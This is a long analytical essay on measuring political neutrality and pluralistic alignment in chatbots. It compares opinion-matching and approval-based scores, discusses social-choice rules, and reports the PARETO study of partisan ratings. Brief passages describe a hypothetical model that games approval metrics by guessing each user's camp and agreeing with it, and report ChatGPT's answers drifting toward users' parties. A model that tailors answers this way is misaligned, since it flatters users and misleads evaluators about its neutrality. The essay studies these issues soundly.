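Under similar assumptions, they also showed that standard training on pooled human preferences has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each query and following that rater's choice. This result requires that the trained model's choices still vary. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, assume instead that such training puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response, which would leave almost no randomness in the model's choices.

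A model that answers at random doesn't necessarily give each group its proportional share. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five people rank blue first and two rank red first. Random dictatorship would answer "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the maximal lottery, a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in pairwise majority votes. In this example, it answers "blue" every time. It mixes answers only if no single option beats all the others, as when majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red.

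### Influence in proportion to size

The case for proportional influence is that a larger group should get a larger share of the answers, but no group's share should fall to zero. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) makes this precise for a setting where each person either likes or dislikes each outcome and a rule chooses a mixture of outcomes. Its unanimous fair share condition requires that if 10% of people have identical preferences, they like the outcome at least 10% of the time. Random dictatorship guarantees this because one of them is the dictator 10% of the time.

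Always choosing the most widely liked outcome fails the condition because it can ignore a minority completely. Maximizing the satisfaction of the worst-off person also fails, because a thousand people with the same preferences then have no more influence than one. The lowest-rate approval score similarly gives a small camp as much weight as a large one, though it compares camps rather than individuals.

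But the guarantee is a minimum, and the matching model may give people no more than that when they could have much more. Aziz and colleagues analyse a variant of random dictatorship, the conditional utilitarian rule, that avoids some of this waste. Each of n people controls 1/n of the probability and assigns it to the outcome with the most support from others, among those they like.

For the two equal camps, the model this rule chooses depends on the tolerance. With two-step tolerance, people at 1 like answers 1, 2 and 3, and people at 5 like 3, 4 and 5. Everyone likes 3, so everyone's share of the probability goes to 3, which gives the consensus model. With one-step tolerance, one camp likes only 1 and 2 and the other likes only 4 and 5, so half the probability goes to each pair. Each camp then likes half of the replies, as it would with the matching model.

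The argument for proportional influence therefore supports opinion matching only if the camps have no acceptable answer in common. Aziz and colleagues prove that when each group likes only its own outcomes, the conditional utilitarian rule and two other well-known rules all give each group a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. But if the camps do have an acceptable answer in common, choosing the matching model halves both camps' approval and benefits neither.

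No mixing rule can guarantee each person a fair share, give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, and always avoid mixtures that could be improved for some people without harming others. The conditional utilitarian rule meets the first two requirements but sometimes fails the third.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about lost welfare. Random dictatorship does badly when the best compromise is unlike anybody's favourite. In the worst case, where a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, it achieves almost none of the possible welfare. They didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the loss there was limited. Still, in the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 raters, random dictatorship left some people worse off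 than if the model had picked between responses by tossing a coin, as did standard training and maximizing total welfare.

### One user and a million users

If a million people, half from each camp, ask the matching model the same question once, then under two-step tolerance about 250,000 people in each camp approve of their reply and about 250,000 reject it. An average-first score of 0.5 accurately describes how the model treats each camp as a whole, but not how it treats any one person, who either approves of the reply or rejects it.

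The more questions a person asks, the closer their approval rate tends to be to the average. Someone who asks 20 such questions, each with an independent draw, can expect to approve of ten replies and has about a 2% chance of approving of five or fewer. Aziz and colleagues similarly say that in public decisions, mixing suits frequent, low-stakes choices, such as dividing broadcasting time among languages. For rare, high-stakes choices, they consider a single outcome best and randomizing a second-best solution. Asking a chatbot one question before voting in a referendum is more like a rare, high-stakes choice.

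*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers state how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgements define success. That statement should include the order of averaging. Average-first scores suit questions about a model's total effect on a population, such as whether one camp gets agreeable answers more often than the other. Lowest-first scores suit cases where each reply must be acceptable to both camps, such as an answer on a public agency's website or a draft statement for a negotiation.

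In private conversations, lowest-first scores seem too strict, because they penalize a reply for displeasing people who will never see it. But if a tester collects approval only from the users who received each reply, a model that correctly guesses each user's camp and agrees with it would get 100% approval in both camps. Its opinion-matching score would also be perfect, because its answers would still split 50–50 overall. Showing every reply to both camps would reveal this strategy, because one camp would reject each reply and the lowest-first score would be 0.

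## A large majority and a small minority

When two camps are the same size, averaging approval over people gives the same result as averaging it over camps. Suppose instead that 80% of people answer 1 and 20% answer 5, and that approval falls linearly with distance, from 1 for a person's own answer to 0 for the opposite answer. The one-sided model always gives the majority's answer.

| | Matching model | One-sided model (always 1) | Consensus model (always 3) |
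|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein score | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average approval across all people | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Approval in the less satisfied camp | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each model comes first on one measure. The matching model gives people in the majority their own answer 80% of the time and people in the minority theirs 20% of the time, so its average approval is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The one-sided model has a higher average approval because the majority approves of all its answers, though the minority approves of none. The consensus model gets an approval of 0.5 from everyone.

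The two approval rows rank the models in opposite orders, so whether approval reverses the opinion-matching order depends on what the tester averages. The consensus model, which is last on opinion matching, ranks first by approval in the less satisfied camp. It stays last by average approval, which only swaps the other two models.

This result can hold even when approval doesn't fall evenly. If everyone approves of their own answer and nobody approves of the opposite one, the consensus model wins the bottom row when more than 20% of each camp approve of the midpoint, and the one-sided model wins the middle row when fewer than 80% do. Between those limits, each of the three measures has a different winner. The limits are 40% and 60% when the public is split 60–40, and they meet at 50% when the camps are equal. The more lopsided the split, the wider the range of midpoint approval over which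 the two kinds of approval favor different models.

### The median and the most common answer

The one-sided and consensus models have the same figures in the first two rows of the table because each model always gives a single answer. The only way to turn the public's distribution into such a model's is to move everyone to that answer. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), which studies disagreement among doctors, includes a short proof. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance between people's answers and the model's. So when approval falls evenly with distance, the model's Wasserstein score equals its average approval across all people.

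The fixed answer with the smallest average distance is the median, the answer with no more than half the people on either side of it. A pairing argument in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) shows why. If we order people by their answers and pair the first with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, any answer between the two members of a pair has the same total distance from them, and any answer outside that range has a larger total. The median lies between the members of every pair, so no other answer has a smaller total distance.

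Total variation distance favours the most common answer instead. Its value for a fixed answer is the share of people who gave a different one. (With squared distances, the best fixed answer is the mean, which is 1.8 in the 80–20 example.)

The median and the most common answer are both 1 in that example, but they can differ. If 40% of people answer 1, 5% answer 2, 20% answer 3, 20% answer 4 and 15% answer 5, the most common answer is 1 and the median is 3. A model that always answers 3 then has a higher Wasserstein score than one that always answers 1 (0.66 compared with 0.59), but its total variation distance is also larger (0.8 compared with 0.6), so the model that always answers 1 is closer by that measure.

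The best fixed answer can also differ between the two measures on real questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* shows a ten-point question on which 37% of a group of American men chose 10 and the rest were spread widely over the scale, while a model answered 5 about 90% of the time. The best fixed answer would have been 10 by total variation, but lower by Wasserstein distance because 63% of the men answered below 10.

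Neither measure gives a minority much influence over which fixed answer scores best. If 80% of people answer 1, the median and the most common answer are both 1, whatever the other 20% answer.

### Approval rates and numbers of approvers

In the 80–20 example, the lowest approval rate and the product of the two camps' rates rank the models in opposite orders if only 30% of each camp approve of the midpoint. The consensus model then scores higher than the matching model on the lowest rate (0.3 to 0.2) but lower on the product (0.09 to 0.16).

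In the earlier example from Blair and colleagues, with 60 approvers in camps of 70 and 30 people, the lowest approval rate is greatest when 42 approvers are in the large camp and 18 are in the small one, while the product of the two rates is greatest when 30 are in each.

Blair and colleagues call the first ideal proportionality, because the approvers come from the camps in proportion to their size. The second, connectivity, counts each pair of approvers from different camps as a connection and selects the answer with the most connections. With 42 and 18 approvers there are 42 × 18 = 756 connections, and with 30 and 30 there are 900. Connectivity seems appropriate if the aim is to find something that many pairs of opponents agree on. But 40 of the 70 people in the large camp reject the answer that scores highest here, so connectivity would be an odd basis for calling a chatbot's reply acceptable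 to both sides.

Even proportional formulas can rank models differently. Blair and colleagues describe a family of them, the *p*-means:

(w·a₁ᵖ + (1 − w)·a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two camps' approval rates, and w is the first camp's share of the population. When p is 1, the formula gives average approval across the population. Lowering p gives more weight to the less satisfied camp, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower of the two rates.

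In the 80–20 example, the one-sided model scores highest when p is above about 0.5, the matching model when p is between −1 and about 0.5, and the consensus model when p is below −1. At p = −1, the matching and consensus models both score 0.5. A tester could therefore put any of the three first by changing only p, without changing the people or their approval rates.

The formulas may disagree less often on real data than these examples suggest. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used Polis conversations with two main opinion groups and found that the lowest rate closely tracked the product.

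### Equal weight for unequal camps

The lowest approval rate across camps gives each camp equal weight, so it can be higher for an answer that far fewer people approve of. Suppose there are 80 people in one camp and 20 in the other, and a new answer raises approval in the small camp from 50% to 60% but lowers it in the large camp from 90% to 60%. Two more people in the small camp approve, and 24 fewer in the large camp do. The lowest rate still rises from 0.5 to 0.6, though the product of the two rates falls from 0.45 to 0.36.

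The main argument for equal weight is that it protects minorities. Average approval would let a developer ignore 20% of users completely, as the one-sided model does. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a study of how Americans rate chatbots' replies, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend equal approval partly because minorities often have less social power. They also say that approval proportional to each side's size may be preferable in some cases.

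The argument against equal weight is that it can give a very small group a veto. If the public splits 99–1 instead of 80–20, the consensus model still gets 0.5 in the less satisfied camp and the one-sided model still gets 0. One person in a hundred can therefore move the winning answer from 1 to 3, which cuts average approval from 0.99 to 0.5. The rule also rewards exaggeration. A minority whose real position is 4 can move the answer halfway between the camps from 2.5 to 3 by claiming to be at 5.

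Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, offers some evidence that small groups can have a lot of power. It publishes a user's note on a post only if raters who usually disagree find the note helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the system's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, the system published none of the helpful notes. But these raters were deliberately misreporting their views rather than objecting sincerely, and Community Notes estimates helpfulness from a statistical model instead of taking the lowest approval rate among groups. The simulation therefore shows that a bridging system can be fragile, but not how often an honest minority would block a good answer.

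A compromise is to make a camp's influence proportional to its size. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, apply the fair-share idea from the previous section to positions on a line. If 20% of people share a position, the chosen answer must give them at least 20% of the greatest possible satisfaction. In the 80–20 example, if satisfaction falls evenly with distance, only the mean, 1.8, meets this condition for both camps. It gives the majority a satisfaction of 0.8 and the minority 0.2. Aziz, Lam and colleagues also prove that only one rule guarantees such shares in general while giving nobody a reason to misreport their position.

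The matching model gets exactly those approval rates in each camp. If approval falls slowly near a person's own answer and faster farther away, always answering 1.8 gets more approval than the matching model in both camps. A five-point scale doesn't include 1.8, but a written reply could lean heavily towards the majority and still concede something to the minority.

Another approach, from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), gives each group a limited veto. A group that makes up 20% of the population can block an answer if its members all prefer more than 80% of the alternatives to it. A group that makes up 80% can do so if its members all prefer more than 20% of them. If the possible answers are spread evenly along the line from 1 to 5, the minority can block everything below 1.8 and the majority can block everything above it, so 1.8 is again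 the only answer left.

The result depends heavily on which alternatives are available. If a language model writes the alternatives and 99% of them are at 3, the majority can't block 3 because too few alternatives lie closer to its own position. The minority can block anything below 3, so the consensus model's answer wins. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the alternatives must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

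Developers can also train models towards proportional influence. Kim, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use pairwise comparisons to estimate how many people hold each set of preferences, and train a model to reflect those shares. An adjustable setting shifts the model towards the answer that beats every other in a majority vote. In the 80–20 example that answer is 1, so changing the setting would move the model from something like the matching model to the one-sided model, without ever producing the consensus model.

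### How the choice of groups changes the ranking

When a tester divides camps into subgroups, the lowest approval rate can only fall or stay the same, because a camp's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates and at least one subgroup must be at or below it. The size of the drop can differ between answers by enough to change their order.

Suppose Answer X gets 65% approval in one camp and 60% in the other, while Answer Y gets 60% and 55%, so X leads in both. Suppose also that the first camp is half renters and half homeowners, that all the renters but only 30% of the homeowners approve of X, and that 60% of each approve of Y. If renters and homeowners are counted as separate groups, X's lowest approval rate falls from 60% to 30%, while Y's stays at 55%. Multiplying the three groups' rates also puts Y ahead, by 0.198 to 0.18.

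A tester could treat the whole population as one group, each person as a separate group, or choose a grouping in between. *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (2026), which studies where to place a facility that serves several groups, points out that using one group amounts to minimizing total distance, while treating each person as a group amounts to minimizing the worst-off person's distance. The middle row of the table at the start of this section is thus the lowest group rate when there is one group, and the bottom row is the lowest when there are two.

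Approval rates measured in small groups are also noisier. If 20 groups each have 25 raters and the true approval rate is 70% in all of them, the lowest measured rate will average about 52%. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in training with MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains a model on human feedback to serve the lowest-scoring group. The method's results for the minority got worse as the minority's share of the raters shrank.

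A tester therefore needs a threshold for which groups to count. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of proportional representation. The tester chooses a number of sides, k, and any group of people with similar views that makes up at least 1/k of the population has a claim to representation. A 20% minority would be guaranteed a place with five sides but not with two.

Adding groups along the same political line may miss the division that matters. Community Notes places all raters on one line, running roughly from political left to right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely independent division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, they found that X had published 71.5% of those that also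 caused little disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful, as Andreou and Sirivianos say. Still, in the data, left and right can give a note similar ratings while people who trust institutions rate it differently from people who don't. When raters are grouped into left and right, that disagreement appears only as somewhat lower approval in both groups.

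Blair and colleagues found that even small differences in how groups are formed can change comments' scores and ranking. They recomputed Polis's scores for a conversation with 371 comments and reproduced them when they used Polis's own groups. When they formed the groups themselves, with a procedure meant to resemble Polis's, roughly one pair of comments in nine switched order, and one comment's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

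### Averaging over many splits

To avoid relying on one set of groups, Blair and colleagues use each statement in a discussion to split the participants. To score Statement X, they take another statement, Y, and separate those who approve of Y from those who don't. They calculate how well X does across that split, repeat this for all the other statements, and average the results.

In the smallest example, four of six people approve of X and two approve of Y. One of the two people who approve of Y also approves of X, as do three of the four who disapprove of Y. The approval rates for X in these two groups are therefore 1/2 and 3/4, so the lowest rate is 1/2 and the product is 3/8.

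*Needs More Ratings* (2026), a proposal for changing how Community Notes publishes notes, says that nobody has formally described what bridging-based ranking guarantees. Blair and colleagues provide part of that description by proving that averaging over these splits is the only method that satisfies three conditions: participants' identities don't matter, duplicating every participant changes nothing, and the score for two sets of statements combined is the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of statements in each.

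The product needs an adjustment before it is averaged, because some splits are more uneven than others. If 30 people on each side approve, out of 100 participants, the product is 0.43 for a 70–30 split but 0.36 for a 50–50 split. Multiplying it by 4w(1 − w), where w is one side's share of the participants, gives 0.36 in both cases. Averaging the adjusted product over all splits gives a score called pairwise disagreement, which adds up how often each pair of people who approve of a statement disagree about other statements.

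Blair and colleagues compared pairwise disagreement, the averaged lowest rate and Polis's own score on ballots from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, on which voters marked every candidate they approved of. In 2002, with 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, Lionel Jospin ranked first under pairwise disagreement, with 40% approval. Jean-Pierre Chevènement ranked first under the other two scores, with 30% approval but a more varied group of supporters.

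The difference was much larger in 2007, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. Both new scores put the centrist François Bayrou first, with 47% approval. Polis's score ranked Bayrou 11th and put Arlette Laguiller first, with 43% approval and a less varied group of supporters.

This comparison somewhat favours pairwise disagreement, because Blair and colleagues judge candidates by their approval rate and by how much their supporters disagree with one another. Pairwise disagreement is the square of the approval rate multiplied by the disagreement among supporters, so it can never choose a candidate who does worse than another on both. Even so, Bayrou's 11th place is hard to defend, because it comes from how Polis's method happened to group the voters.

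A fairer test hid some of the votes and checked how well each score recovered its own original ranking. When fewer than half the votes remained, Polis's rankings became noticeably less accurate, while the new scores held up well. When Blair and colleagues simulated how Polis chooses which comments to show people, its rankings at low voting rates were closer to the reverse of the original order than to the original order itself. Typical Polis datasets contain only about 15.5% of the possible votes.

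They also applied the three scores to a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 participants and 54 comments. Each score chose a different comment:

- Pairwise disagreement chose one that called the measure a good but imperfect start on income inequality, with 72% approval.
- The averaged lowest rate chose one arguing that businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage, with 63%.
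- Polis's score chose one worrying that customers would have to pay more and might go out less, with 59%.

In three smaller datasets, with 60 to 82 voters each, the scores mostly agreed. In two of the datasets, all three scores had the same winner.

Even when scores are averaged over many splits, the tester still has to choose the statements, which now determine the groups. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments, which create splits that don't matter. A tester comparing language models could split the raters by their positions on a list of issues. But if the list had ten questions about taxes and one about abortion, a model whose answers united people who disagree about taxes would have a large advantage over one whose answers united people who disagree about abortion.

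## American partisans rate one-sided, balanced and default answers

Whether approval scores reverse an opinion-matching ranking depends on how people react to answers that don't take their side. Stray and colleagues measured those reactions on 20 American political issues, including abortion, gun control, deportation and student debt. Their dataset, PARETO, released in May 2026, contains 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people.

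### Writing and rating the answers

For each issue, the researchers picked a common survey question with two possible answers, such as whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. A participant's answer, rather than their party, determined their side of that issue. Most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

Stray and colleagues took the prompts from posts on the discussion site Reddit so that the prompts would resemble what people really ask. Each issue has ten prompts, ranging from strongly in favor of the policy to strongly against it. A neutral one is "What are your opinions on gun control?" In a more pointed one, the poster asks how a $15 minimum wage benefits anyone. They changed the wording only lightly, but wrote one prompt themselves because they found no neutral question about school vouchers.

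They then generated eight answers to each of the 200 prompts, or 1,600 in all, with a target length of 150 words:

- Five were default answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The instructions covered only length and formatting.
- Two were one-sided answers, in which GPT-5.4 argued for one side. It had to state the arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters or adding disclaimers.
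- One was a balanced answer, a single reply that sets out the case for each side without choosing between them.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the balanced answers, by combining the two one-sided answers. It shortened each to a paragraph, added an opening that acknowledged both views, and closed with the trade-offs. The two sides' paragraphs had to be equally long, and each came first for half of the prompts on an issue.

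Participants joined through Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. Each received four randomly selected issues. For each issue, they stated their position, read a prompt and one randomly chosen answer, and rated their agreement with seven statements. They didn't know which model had written the answer or what instructions it had followed.

The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Stray and colleagues converted the ratings to numbers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree" in steps of 0.25, and averaged them. A score of 0.68 therefore means the average rating was a little below "agree" (0.75), not that 68% of people approved.

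On average, about 19 people rated each answer, or nine or ten per side if the sides were equal. That is too few to judge a single answer reliably. But each of the eight kinds of answer had about 3,700 readers, or about 190 per issue, so the averages are much more dependable.

### Approval from each side

The first two columns of figures show each side's average approval over the 20 issues. For the last column, Stray and colleagues took the lower of the two sides' approval ratings on each issue, then averaged those ratings over the issues.

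| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Less approving side on each issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One-sided, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

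People on both sides rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued their own case, and rated an answer that argued the opposing case 0.27 lower. If approval fell evenly between the two one-sided answers, the balanced answer would score about 0.61, halfway between them. It scores clearly higher, so approval falls slowly from the own-side answer to the balanced one and faster from there to the opposing one, which is the pattern that produces a reversal.

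A balanced answer differs somewhat from the midpoint of a scale because it presents two positions instead of taking one between them. The survey questions also had no middle option, so each side includes people with mild views, who are probably easier to please than committed partisans.

The default answers leaned liberal, except for Grok's. The gap between liberal and conservative approval was largest for GPT, at 0.12. Telling the same model to write a balanced answer raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.03 among liberals. But the lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers and hate speech most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives.

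Grok's averages are nearly equal, but its answers on some issues lean strongly to one side. Those on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income appealed more to the liberal side, while those on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy appealed more to the conservative side. These leans cancel out in the first two columns but not in the last, where Grok drops to last place among the defaults. The order of averaging therefore matters when combining issues as well as when combining repeated answers to one question.

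### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer as the one with *maximum equal approval*. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval has maximum equal approval.

In the table's averages, Grok's default answers and the balanced answers have the same gap, 0.01, but both sides rate the balanced answers higher, so Grok's aren't on the frontier. Gemini's and Llama's aren't either, because both sides rate Claude's higher than Gemini's and GPT's higher than Llama's. That leaves the two kinds of one-sided answer, the balanced answers, and Claude's and GPT's defaults. Of these five, the balanced answers have the smallest gap. The frontier requirement keeps an answer that both sides hate equally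 from counting as perfectly neutral.

When the researchers applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12. GPT's and Gemini's defaults each had maximum equal approval on three issues, and Claude's on two. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70.

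A tester could also choose from the frontier by the ratio between the two sides' approval, or by the lower of the two. If the frontier had a continuous range of answers, all three rules would pick the point where approval is equal. They can disagree when there are only a few answers. For example, an answer with scores of 0.72 and 0.58 has a smaller gap than one with 0.60 and 0.75, but the lower of its two scores is worse. The choice of rule hardly mattered in PARETO, where the balanced answer won 12 issues under all three.

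### Each side's answer half the time

PARETO didn't include a model that gives each side's answer at random, but the averages make it possible to estimate how one would do. The estimate that follows is an addition to the study, not one of its results. Suppose a model gives the conservative one-sided answer half the time and the liberal one the other half. Its average approval would be

½ (0.74 + 0.47) = 0.605 on the conservative side

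½ (0.48 + 0.75) = 0.615 on the liberal side

The lower of these, 0.605, is well below the balanced answer's 0.68 and also below Claude's 0.64 and Gemini's 0.62, but it is level with or slightly above the other three models' default answers. A model that argues for one side in every reply would thus score about as well as three widely used chatbots given no instruction to take sides.

The result depends on the scoring rule. If the score is the product of the two sides' approval rates, the mixture gets 0.37, below GPT's 0.43 and Llama's 0.41. It beats only Grok, whose slightly lower score also rounds to 0.37. GPT and Llama get much higher approval from the liberal side than the mixture does, an advantage that the lowest-rate rule does not count.

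Scoring each reply before averaging lowers the mixture's score far more. The less approving side gives the conservative answer 0.48 and the liberal answer 0.47, so the mixture scores about 0.475, no better than the one-sided answers. The balanced answer scores 0.67 even when the less approving side is picked separately for each issue.

On a question with two options and an evenly split public, the mixture is the matching model and gets a perfect opinion-matching score of 1. A balanced answer takes no position, so a tester who sorts replies into the two options has nothing to score. If the tester instead places it halfway between the options, its Wasserstein score is 0.5, like the consensus model's earlier. Approval therefore ranks the balanced answer above the mixture, while opinion matching ranks it below or leaves it out.

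An even split in public opinion is close to the best case for the matching model's approval. If 60% of the public were on the liberal side, the model would give the liberal answer 60% of the time, and its approval on the conservative side would drop to 0.58, below all five defaults. If 80% were on the liberal side, its approval on the conservative side would be 0.52.

The estimate uses averages over 20 issues, so the order could differ on any one of them. The published figures are also rounded to two decimals, which is enough to make the comparison with GPT and Grok uncertain. The larger uncertainty is that nobody has tested such a model. Participants who were shown a one-sided answer in PARETO in effect got one of the two at random, so 0.605 and 0.615 should be about right for people who read a single reply. But those participants did not know that the reply could have argued the opposite.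 Someone who asked twice and got two confident, contradictory answers might well trust neither.

### Issues where balance costs more

On some issues, partisans' approval dropped by much more than 0.06 when the answer was balanced instead of favoring their side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower (out of 100) for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. Liberals' approval dropped by 14 points on moving police funding to social services.

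Each side's loss from the balanced answer is how far they rate it below their own side's answer. They prefer the balanced answer to the mixture only if this loss is less than half the gap between their ratings of the two one-sided answers. The gap averages 27 points, so the limit is 13.5. Liberals' loss on police funding is close to that limit. Conservatives' loss on abortion is about 26 points, so they would prefer the mixture unless the gap on that issue is more than 52 points. The gap on abortion could be that wide, but it is quite possible that conservatives would prefer the mixture.

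Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses in approval to people disapproving of any mention of the other side, since the balanced answers gave both sides equal space. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But equal space doesn't guarantee equally good arguments, and a weak paragraph for one side would also lower that side's approval.

These losses are one reason to distinguish approval from viewpoint coverage, the share of distinct viewpoints whose holders feel represented by one reply. Although adding a viewpoint can't lower coverage, it can lose the approval of everyone who finds that viewpoint offensive.

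Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and a language model sorted the comments by reason. When people strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% of their comments included a complaint of false balance, meaning that the answer treated two positions as equally well supported when they weren't. The figure was 6% for disliked default answers and 7% for one-sided ones.

However, only 4% of people strongly disliked the balanced answers, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. False-balance complaints therefore came from about 0.4% of all readers for both balanced and default answers, and 1% for one-sided answers. Oddly, one-sided answers drew such complaints too, which suggests that the sorting of complaints was fairly rough.

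A more common complaint about disliked balanced answers, made in 45% of comments, was that they were one-sided. This fits the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Unclear writing came up in 20% of these comments, twice the rate for default answers.

The wording of the rating statement also affects the results. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2 points on average between one-sided and balanced answers. Many people evidently liked an answer less for including the other side without finding it any less fair. A developer who cares about perceived fairness would conclude that balance barely lowers it, while one who worries about losing users might give more weight to approval.

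### The case for approval from both sides

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed maximum equal approval before the study and explained why simpler definitions fail. If neutrality meant never changing anybody's political views, a developer could train for it by penalizing any shift in how people intend to vote, but the model would have to hide good arguments and relevant facts from anyone who might find them convincing. Asking a chatbot to be objective doesn't help much either, because an answer can mislead with true statements by omitting some facts and stressing others.

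Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a different standard, which *Clash of Languages* (2026) adopts. A language model reads a chatbot's replies to a "pro" request and a "con" request on the same topic. It judges whether the replies are even-handed and whether the chatbot refused or hedged more in one of them. This is much cheaper than surveying thousands of people. But the test compares replies to different requests, so a chatbot can pass by arguing equally well for whichever side the user asks about, whereas maximum equal approval requires a single reply to satisfy both sides.

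Stray and colleagues support their standard with arguments from political philosophy. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that people who can't refute the reasons on the opposite side have no ground for preferring either opinion. They need to hear the other side's best case, which a good balanced answer gives them. This is a strong argument for the content of such answers but a weaker one for scoring them by approval, because Mill's reasoning applies just as much to readers who hate being shown the other side.

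Another argument comes from John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". Behind the veil, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people know nothing about their own characteristics, values or social circumstances. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion debate they would be on would have no reason to want a chatbot that favored either side. Stray and colleagues add that maximizing equal approval also maximizes the lower of the two sides' approval, in line with Rawls's concern for the worst off.

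But people who don't know their own position don't have to reach Rawls's conclusion. *Original Position Arguments* recounts Harsanyi's reply that they should treat every position as equally likely and choose whatever gives the highest average.

In PARETO, Harsanyi's and Rawls's standards lead to different answers only when the majority is very large. Replacing the balanced answer with the majority's one-sided answer raises approval by 0.06 among the majority and lowers it by 0.21 among the minority. Average approval, which is Harsanyi's standard, therefore rises only if the majority makes up more than about 78% of the public. Below that share, the balanced answer beats both one-sided answers by both standards.

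Stray and colleagues seem to rely most on a practical argument. In conflict mediation, neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both parties. They argue that a chatbot everyone trusts is better for a democracy than several rival chatbots, each trusted by one group. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also warns that chatbots may split along ideological lines.

In PARETO, people who approved of an answer also tended to say they trusted the AI and would use it again. Smaller experiments are consistent with this. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot and 5.17 for one that agreed with the participant, both significantly higher than the 4.56 for one that disagreed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found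 that a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased.

However, what people say they trust may not predict what they choose. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could pick a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most people in both groups clearly preferred a chatbot that shared their politics, but the result doesn't show how many would have chosen it over a balanced one.

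Even a single chatbot may not give all its users the same information. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections. When the memory feature let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, its answers shifted towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. That shift is very small, but PARETO couldn't have detected even a large one because it didn't tailor answers to their readers.

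As an alternative, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes a menu of ideological "lenses" that lets users choose the perspective they want, so the chatbot doesn't have to infer it. Stray objects that society can do better than steer people into filter bubbles. The menu also doesn't remove the need for a neutral standard, because the prototype first shows every user a default answer meant to be neutral, and somebody has to decide what that answer should be.

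### Objections about truth and power

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. Stray agrees that AI systems can't and shouldn't be free of values, and points out that developers already build in moral commitments, such as refusing to help with crimes. On this view, neutrality concerns only how a system treats people whose values conflict. But people disagree politically about which commitments to build in and which conflicts to stay out of, and approval ratings can't settle that disagreement.

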